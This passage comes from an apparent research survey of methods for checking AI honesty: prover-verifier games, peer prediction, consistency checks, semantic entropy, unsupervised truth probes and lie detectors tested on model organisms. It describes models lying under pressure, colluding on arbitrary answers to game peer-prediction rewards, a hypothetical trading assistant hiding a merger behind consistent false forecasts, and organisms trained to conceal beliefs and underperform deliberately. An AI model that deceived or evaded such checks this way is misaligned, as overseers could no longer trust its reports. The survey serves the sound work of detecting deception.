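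*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, used one model as both a helpful and a "sneaky" prover. Training rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions to school mathematics problems that convinced a verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier was trained on both kinds of solution. During training, people working under time limits got better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at checking the sneaky ones. Because the same process also produces more convincing wrong answers, developers need some way to ensure that they are using the helpful prover.

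Training the helpful prover to be clear also made it less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solving to one model and trains another to turn its solutions into checkable proofs. In theory, this translator is faithful to the solver at the game's equilibrium, which makes it similar to the direct translator that the Alignment Research Center was looking for. But training the verifier and the sneaky translator requires correct answers, which developers don't have for unverifiable questions.

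### One model questioning another

Cross-examination can also work without an opposing debater. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model made a factual claim and a second model, the examiner, asked it questions and follow-ups before deciding whether the claim was correct. The examiner asked six or seven questions on average. When the first model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage, the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, and the model gave a different answer, "Hymenaeus".

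When ChatGPT was both the examiner and the model being examined, and a majority vote over three examinations decided the result, the examiner rejected between 76% and 84% of false claims on four sets of questions. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36%. On PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the published figures imply that about 85% of true claims and 16% of false ones survived the examination, so a true claim was about 5.3 times as likely to survive as a false one.

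That is useful evidence about a model making honest mistakes, as ChatGPT presumably was. Nobody had trained it to keep its answers consistent. The researchers also asked models to invent false claims, and the examiners rejected most of them, but the examinees had not been trained to defend those claims either. The cases where the examiner accepted a false claim are more relevant to a model practised at bluffing. In about 80% of such cases in a sample the researchers read, the examinee had supported the claim with false answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may have held a large set of wrong facts that agreed with one another.

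### Paying for truth without an answer key

Economists have worked out how to reward honesty by comparing the answers that several people or models give to the same question. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, in which each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions also earn points.

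Suppose 30% of analysts say that a merger is coming, but the average prediction was that 10% would say so. "Merger" scores log₂(30/10), or about 1.6 bits, and "no merger" scores log₂(70/90), or about −0.4. Someone who believes in the merger should take their own belief as a sign that others share it, and so expect "merger" to be a more common answer than the rest of the group predicts. If everyone else is honest, and the group is large and starts from the same assumptions, people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, even if it is wrong.

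*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related method, peer prediction, to language models. A model's answer earns a reward if it helps another model, the "expert", predict what a third will say. In one experiment, peer prediction restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost in earlier training, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Models used as ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew.

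Such methods guarantee that a model gains nothing by lying if the others are honest, but they don't rule out all the models lying together. Suppose two models answer questions about whether companies will merge, and in half the cases they will. Each model's belief is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The expert has learned how often their answers match, and scores one model's answer by how many bits of information it gives about the other's.

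| What both models do | Answers match | Answers true | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their beliefs | 68% | 80% | 0.10 bits |
| Report the opposite | 68% | 20% | 0.10 bits |
| Always say "no merger" | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Say "merger" if the company's name has an even number of letters | 100% | about 50% | about 1 bit |

Always giving the same answer scores zero, because the expert can predict it without help. But lying every time scores as well as honesty, and following an arbitrary rule scores about ten times as high, as long as the expert doesn't discover the rule. Even if a company is certain not to merge, both models score well by saying it will.

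Models could arrive at such a rule without communicating, because similar training can lead them to the same one. The Alignment Research Center raises this possibility in its objection to making several reporters agree. Models trained to be believable could all give whatever answer the judge would believe. If the expert can also predict that answer, the models get little reward for repeating it. If predicting it takes a stronger model than the expert, the models can agree on it and be rewarded.

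## Measurements of consistency against known truth

Answers can be consistent without being true, because two models can follow the same arbitrary rule or one model can keep to a single false story. To measure how often this happens, researchers have compared consistency with truth on questions whose answers they already knew and on forecasts whose outcomes became known later.

### One violation proves an error

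Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave consistency checks a general form. The tester chooses a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds for the questions, Q must hold for the correct answers. A model f is consistent if, for all questions x₁, x₂ and so on,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

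For example, P could be "the first event can't happen without the second" and Q could be "the first event's probability is no higher than the second's". To be consistent, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, then three years away, had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

If the answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. Passing doesn't show that the answers are right. A model that gave Argentina a 1% chance of winning and a 2% chance of surviving the group stage would pass, and so would one that said 50% and 90%. Even many passes don't show that a model is always consistent, because there are always more questions to ask, and for most rules it is hard to prove that a model never breaks them.

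Chess engines play far better than people, so few people can tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. But even a beginner can see that some positions are equivalent. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board changes nothing. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues used such rules to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

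| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

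Large failures were rare, occurring in 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it put Black's chance at zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The measured failure rate also depended on how the test positions were chosen. In one comparison, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of test positions, while three runs of a search that repeatedly modified the worst failures found them in 0.08% to 0.2%. Passing a test on random questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass on questions chosen to expose its failures.

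The legal tests used decisions that people often dispute. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then asked again after making the records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. In another test, a smaller model predicted whether court cases involved human rights violations. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed 50% of its predictions of "no violation" and 7% of its predictions of "violation".

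Language models did worse on forecasting. The table gives the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall, and record times never get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

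The rows are not strictly comparable, because the threshold for a strong violation differs between tests. For an event and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The measure for Bayes' rule takes a square root, so a gap of just over four percentage points between two products that should be equal counts as strong. Even so, random variation between runs explained fewer than a fifth of the strong violations, and these models were unreliable.

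The researchers also tried to reduce violations of one rule and measured the effect on the others. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule didn't change significantly. This was a small experiment with prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that a model made to pass one check has acquired a coherent picture of the world.

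### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Suppose the trading assistant forecasts a 40% chance that the companies will announce a merger this year, a 50% chance that regulators will approve the merger if it is announced, and a 30% chance of both. The first two figures imply that the third should be 40% × 50% = 20%, so the three can't all be right.

The owner can't tell which figure is wrong, because changing the first to 60%, the second to 75% or the third to 20% would make them consistent. But a trader who could bet against the assistant at these prices would make money whatever happened. In the table, each full ticket pays $1 if its event occurs, and the trader gets a refund on the approval ticket if there is no merger.

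| Trade | Merger approved | Merger blocked | No merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on "merger and approval" for $0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |
| Buy half a ticket on "merger" for $0.20 | +$0.30 | +$0.30 | −$0.20 |
| Buy a ticket on "approval if there is a merger" for $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profits of this kind to score inconsistency. Their score assumes a particular type of automated market, in which prices respond to trades. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the score is

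−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% score about 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%, but the second scores higher because it includes a near-certain forecast, and the score penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

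### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Forecasts allow a direct test because later events show whether they were right. Paleka and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini about events from May to August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. They applied ten consistency rules to related questions.

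The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly inconsistency, measured by guaranteed profit, correlated with poor Brier scores across the forecasters.

| Measure | Prediction websites | News questions |
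|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts, as in the merger example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded questions | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency with the conditional rule predicted accuracy well. But on the most obvious check, which compares the probabilities given to an event and its opposite, more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate on the news questions. This may be partly because a poor forecaster can pass that check easily. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything perfectly satisfies the rules about opposites and rewording, but it fails the conditional rule, which requires it to answer 25% (50% × 50%) for both events happening.

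Together, the ten rules predicted accuracy only slightly better than the knowledge test did. A second way of scoring inconsistency did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce some correlation even if consistency had no predictive value of its own. The models tested are now several generations old.

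Next they tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, found the consistent set of probabilities that would earn the most guaranteed profit against its answers, and used those instead. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. The merger example may explain why. If the assistant is right about the 30% and wrong about the 40%, spreading the correction over all three figures improves the 40% forecast but makes the 30% forecast worse.

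These correlations reflect ability, since nobody had trained the models to make their forecasts believable. To hide the merger, a trading assistant could give figures that are all consistent with each other: a 3% chance of a merger, a 97% chance of no merger, an 80% chance of approval if there is a merger, and a 2.4% chance of both merger and approval.

Enough later outcomes could expose a dishonest assistant. Suppose the assistant correctly believes that each of many mergers has a 55% chance of happening, but always says 3%. Its expected Brier score is about 0.52, while honest forecasts would score about 0.25, and a few dozen outcomes would usually be enough to show the difference. But a model optimised for credibility has good reason to be accurate about forecasts that the owner will check, so a good record on those is weaker evidence of honesty on questions such as why the assistant bought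 the shares.

### Asking the same question many times

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. In free text, different wordings of the same answer would look like disagreement, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues compared the answers' meanings instead (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

Their method first draws ten answers from the model, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second model then checks whether each of two answers implies the other. If so, they go into the same group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other when the question is about the capital of France. The probability of a group, P(c), is the total probability of the answers in it, or simply the share of the ten answers that fall into it. The semantic entropy is

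SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

with the sum taken over all the groups.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven mean one thing and three another, it is about 0.61, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 2.3. When the researchers asked what the protein STARD10 does, one model's answers included regulating cell movement, genetic recombination and fat metabolism. When they asked which country has fado as its national music, the model's answer was always Portugal.

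Semantic entropy is designed to detect what the researchers call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested it on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and simple mathematics, using six open models. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.69. A probe, which is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text), also scored 0.69, even though it had been trained on labelled examples.

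For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered them afresh. Checking the claims against the new answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The method works because a model that made up a birthplace once will probably make up a different one next time.

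The method doesn't always group answers sensibly. When some answers gave the launch of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, it treated them as different and flagged a correct answer. The more important limitation is that it misses errors that don't vary. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers will repeat it and the entropy will be zero. The trading assistant will likewise say ten times that the shares looked cheap. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method isn't meant for such errors, or for a model that lies in pursuit of a reward.

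### Errors that do not vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent only if 15 randomly sampled answers and the model's most likely answer all meant the same wrong thing. They tested nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors as small ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models grow.

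Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, mostly below chance (0.5). By definition, a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so the method tends to rate these errors as more reliable than correct answers. Probes trained on labelled errors also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they remained well above chance.

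Later studies have looked at stronger models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a university course had collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

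GPT-4.1's majority answer was right in 48% of all cases and 52% of those with high agreement. High agreement was therefore only about 1.17 times as likely when the model was right as when it was wrong. This happens to match the ratio for people deciding whether strangers are telling the truth. The course's records did not include the exact model versions, but Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller repeat with a known version. Some of the test's official answers may also be wrong, which would make the model look worse than it is.

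A follow-up test collected ten answers from each model to each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 showed high agreement among its answers on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, but it was wrong on just 20% of its high-agreement questions. These rates are imprecise because the test had only 48 questions.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of the questions. It also avoided option D regardless of where the correct answer appeared. Asking again with the options in the same order would not have revealed this.

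Models that reason before answering may be more likely to repeat an error. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about the model the same. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if four of eight answers are wrong and three of those four are identical, the probability is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 50%.

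With reasoning, this probability rose in all ten comparisons, across five tests and both model sizes. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on a set of mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond. The result held when Althoubi compared only questions that both versions got wrong at least twice. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but repeating the question will expose a smaller share of them.

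An obvious remedy is to ask several different models, as *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. On questions where one 14-billion-parameter model made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, about twice as often as their individual tendencies would predict. Each question had only three wrong options, which makes matching errors more likely than in free text. But companies also train their models on similar data, so a second model may share the first one's mistakes.

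Consistency between different tasks has a similar weakness. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something that fitted a description and then to judge whether it did. In one task, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to answer it. The models whose judgments matched their own output more often also repeated more of the medical errors that doctors had identified in a separate dataset, even after the researchers allowed for scores on standard tests. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes such errors. Consistency and error could still occur together, because a model that applies the same mistaken idea when writing and when reviewing will approve its own mistake.

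Passing a check in neutral conditions is also weak evidence of how a model will answer when a user pushes for an answer. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, had models write true and false statements about 1,000 well-known films, then classify them without seeing the original labels. GPT-5's classifications matched its original labels for 98.9% of its statements. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". GPT-5 agreed that there was such a scene for 46% of the films, and for 68% after one more prompt. The researchers estimate that about 12% of the films actually mention Hitler.

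Claude Opus 4 was less consistent about its own statements (93.4%) but confirmed such a scene in only 8% of films at first and 9% after the second prompt. Since both figures are below 12%, it must also have failed to confirm some real references. Scepticism towards the user improved its score but did not necessarily make its answers better informed.

### Searching inside the model for something that behaves like truth

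The measurements so far compare a model's stated answers. Researchers have also looked for consistency inside models, hoping to find what a model believes even when its answers don't reflect it. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and others introduced in 2022, does this without labels marking which statements are true.

The method turns each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and records the model's activations for both. A model will represent the words "yes" and "no" differently whatever the question, so the method subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" statements from those of each "yes" statement, and does the same for "no". The result should depend more on whether the statement is true.

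A probe then gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying the activations by a set of weights, adding them up and squashing the total into that range. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If p⁺ is the score of the "yes" version and p⁻ that of the "no" version, the loss for that question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average loss. The first term of the loss penalises scores that don't add up to 1, since exactly one of the two statements should be true. The second stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for scores of 1 and 0. On ten standard datasets, the method did better than asking the model directly.

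Scores of 0 and 1 have no loss either. The method can therefore find a direction that separates true from false without showing which end is true. In experiments, researchers often use the correct answers to choose the end that works better, which they couldn't do for questions whose answers can't be checked.

A more serious objection is that many other features have the same structure. Suppose a prompt mentions a professor's opinion on each question. The feature "the professor would agree" gives opposite values to the two versions of every question, so its loss can also be zero. For 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to assign confident and opposite scores to the two versions, and all of them have zero loss, so the loss alone can't identify the true one. The method works only if truth is easier to read from the activations than those other features are.

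In 2023, Farquhar and others demonstrated the problem using prompts in which a character expressed an opinion. The search could find whether a statement agreed with the character instead of whether it was true. The alternative to truth that matters most for honesty is "a judge would believe this", which has the same structure. A probe that found it would reproduce the human simulator's answers even though it reads the model's activations.

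### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, which Wen and others introduced in 2025, searches for a set of true or false labels for unlabelled statements, instead of a direction. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. For small training sets, models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on the correct ones.

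The approach relies on the model already having a concept of truth that makes the correct labels easy to predict. Suppose there are 20 statements, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 90% when it sees the other 19. The labels' score, the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, is about −2.1. Arbitrary labels that the model can only guess score much lower, at about −13.9. But if the statements are political and the model can predict "sounds liberal" with 95% confidence, labels based on politics score about −1.0, which is higher than the correct labels. Penalising contradictions won't help if none of the liberal-sounding statements contradict one another.

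### Tests under less favourable conditions

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argued that unsupervised elicitation methods had succeeded partly because the test data suited them. The standard datasets often have equal numbers of true and false examples, a definite answer to every question, and no feature more prominent than truth. For each of these advantages, the researchers built datasets that lacked it.

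The study tested contrast-consistent search and a simpler related method that uses the direction in which the "yes" and "no" activations differ most. It replaced internal coherence maximisation with bootstrapped prompting, which needs less computation. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels examples and then uses those labels to guide a second round of labelling. The study also tested easy-to-hard methods, which learn from simple questions with known answers, in this case about which number is larger. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

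In the first challenge, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a line giving a professor's opinion of the answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random, so following the professor would be right only half the time. This line lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the distracting feature is.

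The next datasets contained naturally occurring competing features. Political comments from a fact-checking website had one label for accuracy and another, unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the comments were accurate, every method except a combination of many probes still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. On comments from news sites, every method except bootstrapped prompting identified toxic comments about as well as sexually explicit ones, or better, even when the prompt asked only about explicitness, so no method avoided the problem on both datasets.

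Unbalanced data caused trouble for a different reason. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "yes" version is true and every "no" version is false, so subtracting the two averages also removes the difference between true and false. As expected, both unsupervised probes did significantly worse when all the solutions were correct. When all were incorrect, the probes did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers because the same reasoning applies.

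Security work is likely to involve data of this kind, because most of the computer commands being monitored are harmless. The researchers tested whether each method ranked harmful sequences of ten commands as more suspicious than safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used those examples, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

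The data may also have contained misleading clues. According to the researchers' shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), performance was already low on balanced data because of features such as answer length. This makes it harder to tell how much of the failure the imbalance caused.

The third challenge was to recognise questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions near one end of its scale, incorrect ones near the other, and value judgements in the middle. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics:

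relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of scores from both kinds of question. The result is close to 1 if all the value judgements sit in the middle of the scale, and 0.5 if a method treats both kinds of question alike.

Every method scored below 0.6, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Contrast-consistent search partly separated the mathematics questions from the political ones instead of true answers from false ones. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its labels agreed with one another very well, as they were meant to, but they identified political leaning. A user who saw only the confident scores would have had no sign that the political questions had no correct answer.

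Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined many different probes, in the hope that at least some would track truth. The other trained a probe on both the unlabelled hard questions and the labelled easy ones, so that the easy ones might rule out irrelevant features. Both remedies sometimes helped, as with the political comments, but no method did reliably well on all three challenges.

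The tests show that the search can go wrong without any deception, just because the model represents something else more prominently than truth. None of the models had learned to hide what it knew, so the tests could not establish whether a model could deliberately interfere with such a search. They also left out methods that retrain the whole model, and few real tasks would mix school mathematics with political opinions.

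In real use, nobody would have the correct labels that revealed these failures. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses such a method to detect AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method had settled on the wrong feature, it would keep producing confident and consistent labels, and the developer might not find out until it failed catastrophically.

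## Tests of lie detectors on models known to lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they already know are lies. The experiments on unsupervised searches for truth did not provide these. Other researchers have obtained models that make false statements contradicting the models' own beliefs, mixed those statements with honest ones, and checked whether a detector can tell the lies from the honest statements without seeing the labels.

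The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest statements. A detector that labels every statement honest is right about all of the honest statements and none of the lies, so it scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Researchers with an answer key can fairly easily show that a statement is false, but showing that the model believes it is false is harder. To test lie detectors, some researchers prompt an ordinary model to lie, others train a model to conceal a secret, and others use released models that their developers trained to withhold facts.

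### Lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, has 1,500 cases in which prompts give a model a reason to say something false, usually without ordering it to lie. In one case, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a medicine. A manager wants the model to blame faulty packaging instead of possible contamination, and a customer asks whether the medicine was unsafe.

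When the model's instructions contain the truth, the researchers take that truth as the model's belief. For general facts, they compare the answer the model gives under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no questions, add two indirect ones. If these answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no settled belief and don't count a lie. They don't count evasive answers as lies either.

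When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its last answer had been true, its replies matched the resulting labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

The main results come from one attempt at each case. Ren and colleagues also ran the pressured prompt ten times and counted every case in which the model lied at least once. The share of cases with a lie rose from 26.6% to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 44.5% to 63.0% for GPT-4o, so a single attempt missed roughly a third of the cases in which each model would sometimes lie. Claude must have lied often in some cases and rarely or never in most, because a 26.6% chance of lying in every case would have produced at least one lie in about 95% of them over ten attempts.

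### Acting, changed beliefs and reflexes

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such answers are good examples of deception. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers have too few clear examples of it to test a detector.

A model that is playing a part may not be trying to deceive anyone. In another MASK case, the model's role is to guard a secret facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would most likely send prompts like those in MASK, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

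A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked. So Gemini may be sincere when it says it is Qwen, even though it gives a different answer in other conversations.

Some false answers look more like reflexes than attempts to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably following a reflex rather than trying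 to make Alice believe something.

Researchers can avoid some of this by ignoring intent and asking only whether the model believes what it says. That is closer to what matters for unverifiable questions, but they still have to determine what the model believes while it is answering. This is hard because a model can produce the same words when it is playing a role, when it believes the role, or when it is responding automatically.

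### Training models to keep secrets

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to build a test that meets these objections. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false when it makes it. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes it isn't.

They first surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. For most families, they found limited evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Many of the models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without such training. The ordinary version falsely confessed in answer to 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions, for instance by saying that it had a hidden objective.

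Cooney and colleagues then made 13 organisms of their own, with seven hidden behaviours between them, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. Two organisms were trained to assume that the user was a woman, and two that the user was a man. The others invented citations when discussing AI safety, made deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English, promoted themselves, flattered researchers from Anthropic, or steered users away from anything that might harm animals.

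To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and had the model follow them on about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. A second model made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then trained the original model to produce the corrected answers without the instructions.

The model organisms reason about their secrets in writing before they reply, then deny them in the reply. One that believed its user was a woman used the feminine "je suis allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

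The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed a belief that contradicted the lie. A model can learn to recite such reasoning, so they also checked whether the belief affected its behaviour in new situations. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of new cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one, and the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. The researchers were not aiming for 100%, because an organism does not need to use its secret every time. An earlier organism that was supposed to believe its user was female had assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

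### Four ways to detect a lie

One detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning but not the instructions that may have told the model to lie. The judge looks for signs of what the model believes and rates, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

Goldowsky-Dill and others introduced the Apollo probe in 2025. It is trained on the model's activations for factual statements that come after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and it learns how the activations differ between the two cases. Its score for an answer is the average of its scores for all the words.

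The Did-You-Lie probe was new. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no. A model that lied may well lie again, but its activations may still differ from those behind an honest "no". To train the probe, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in and told them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.

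The fourth detector, which Pacchiardi and others introduced in 2023, uses 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. It measures how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the model's answer to each, and a simple classifier checks the results for a pattern typical after a lie.

Cooney and colleagues trained the last three detectors separately for each model, including each organism. They set the thresholds so that each detector would flag 1% of answers to routine requests.

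### From instructed lies to trained ones

For comparison, the researchers built a set of about 5,000 instructed lies and honest answers to trivia questions. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the prompts that encouraged lying also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly after a neutral prompt.

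| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | about 0.95 | 0.82 |

The figures in the table are median balanced accuracies. The judge's figure for instructed lies is the median of its published scores on individual models. Cooney and colleagues say the fall is measured against the same two Qwen models before training, but the individual scores don't quite fit that. On instructed lies from those two models, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88, and the unrelated questions method scored 0.76 and 0.80. The probe's accuracy therefore fell by more than the table suggests, and the accuracy of the unrelated questions method fell by less.

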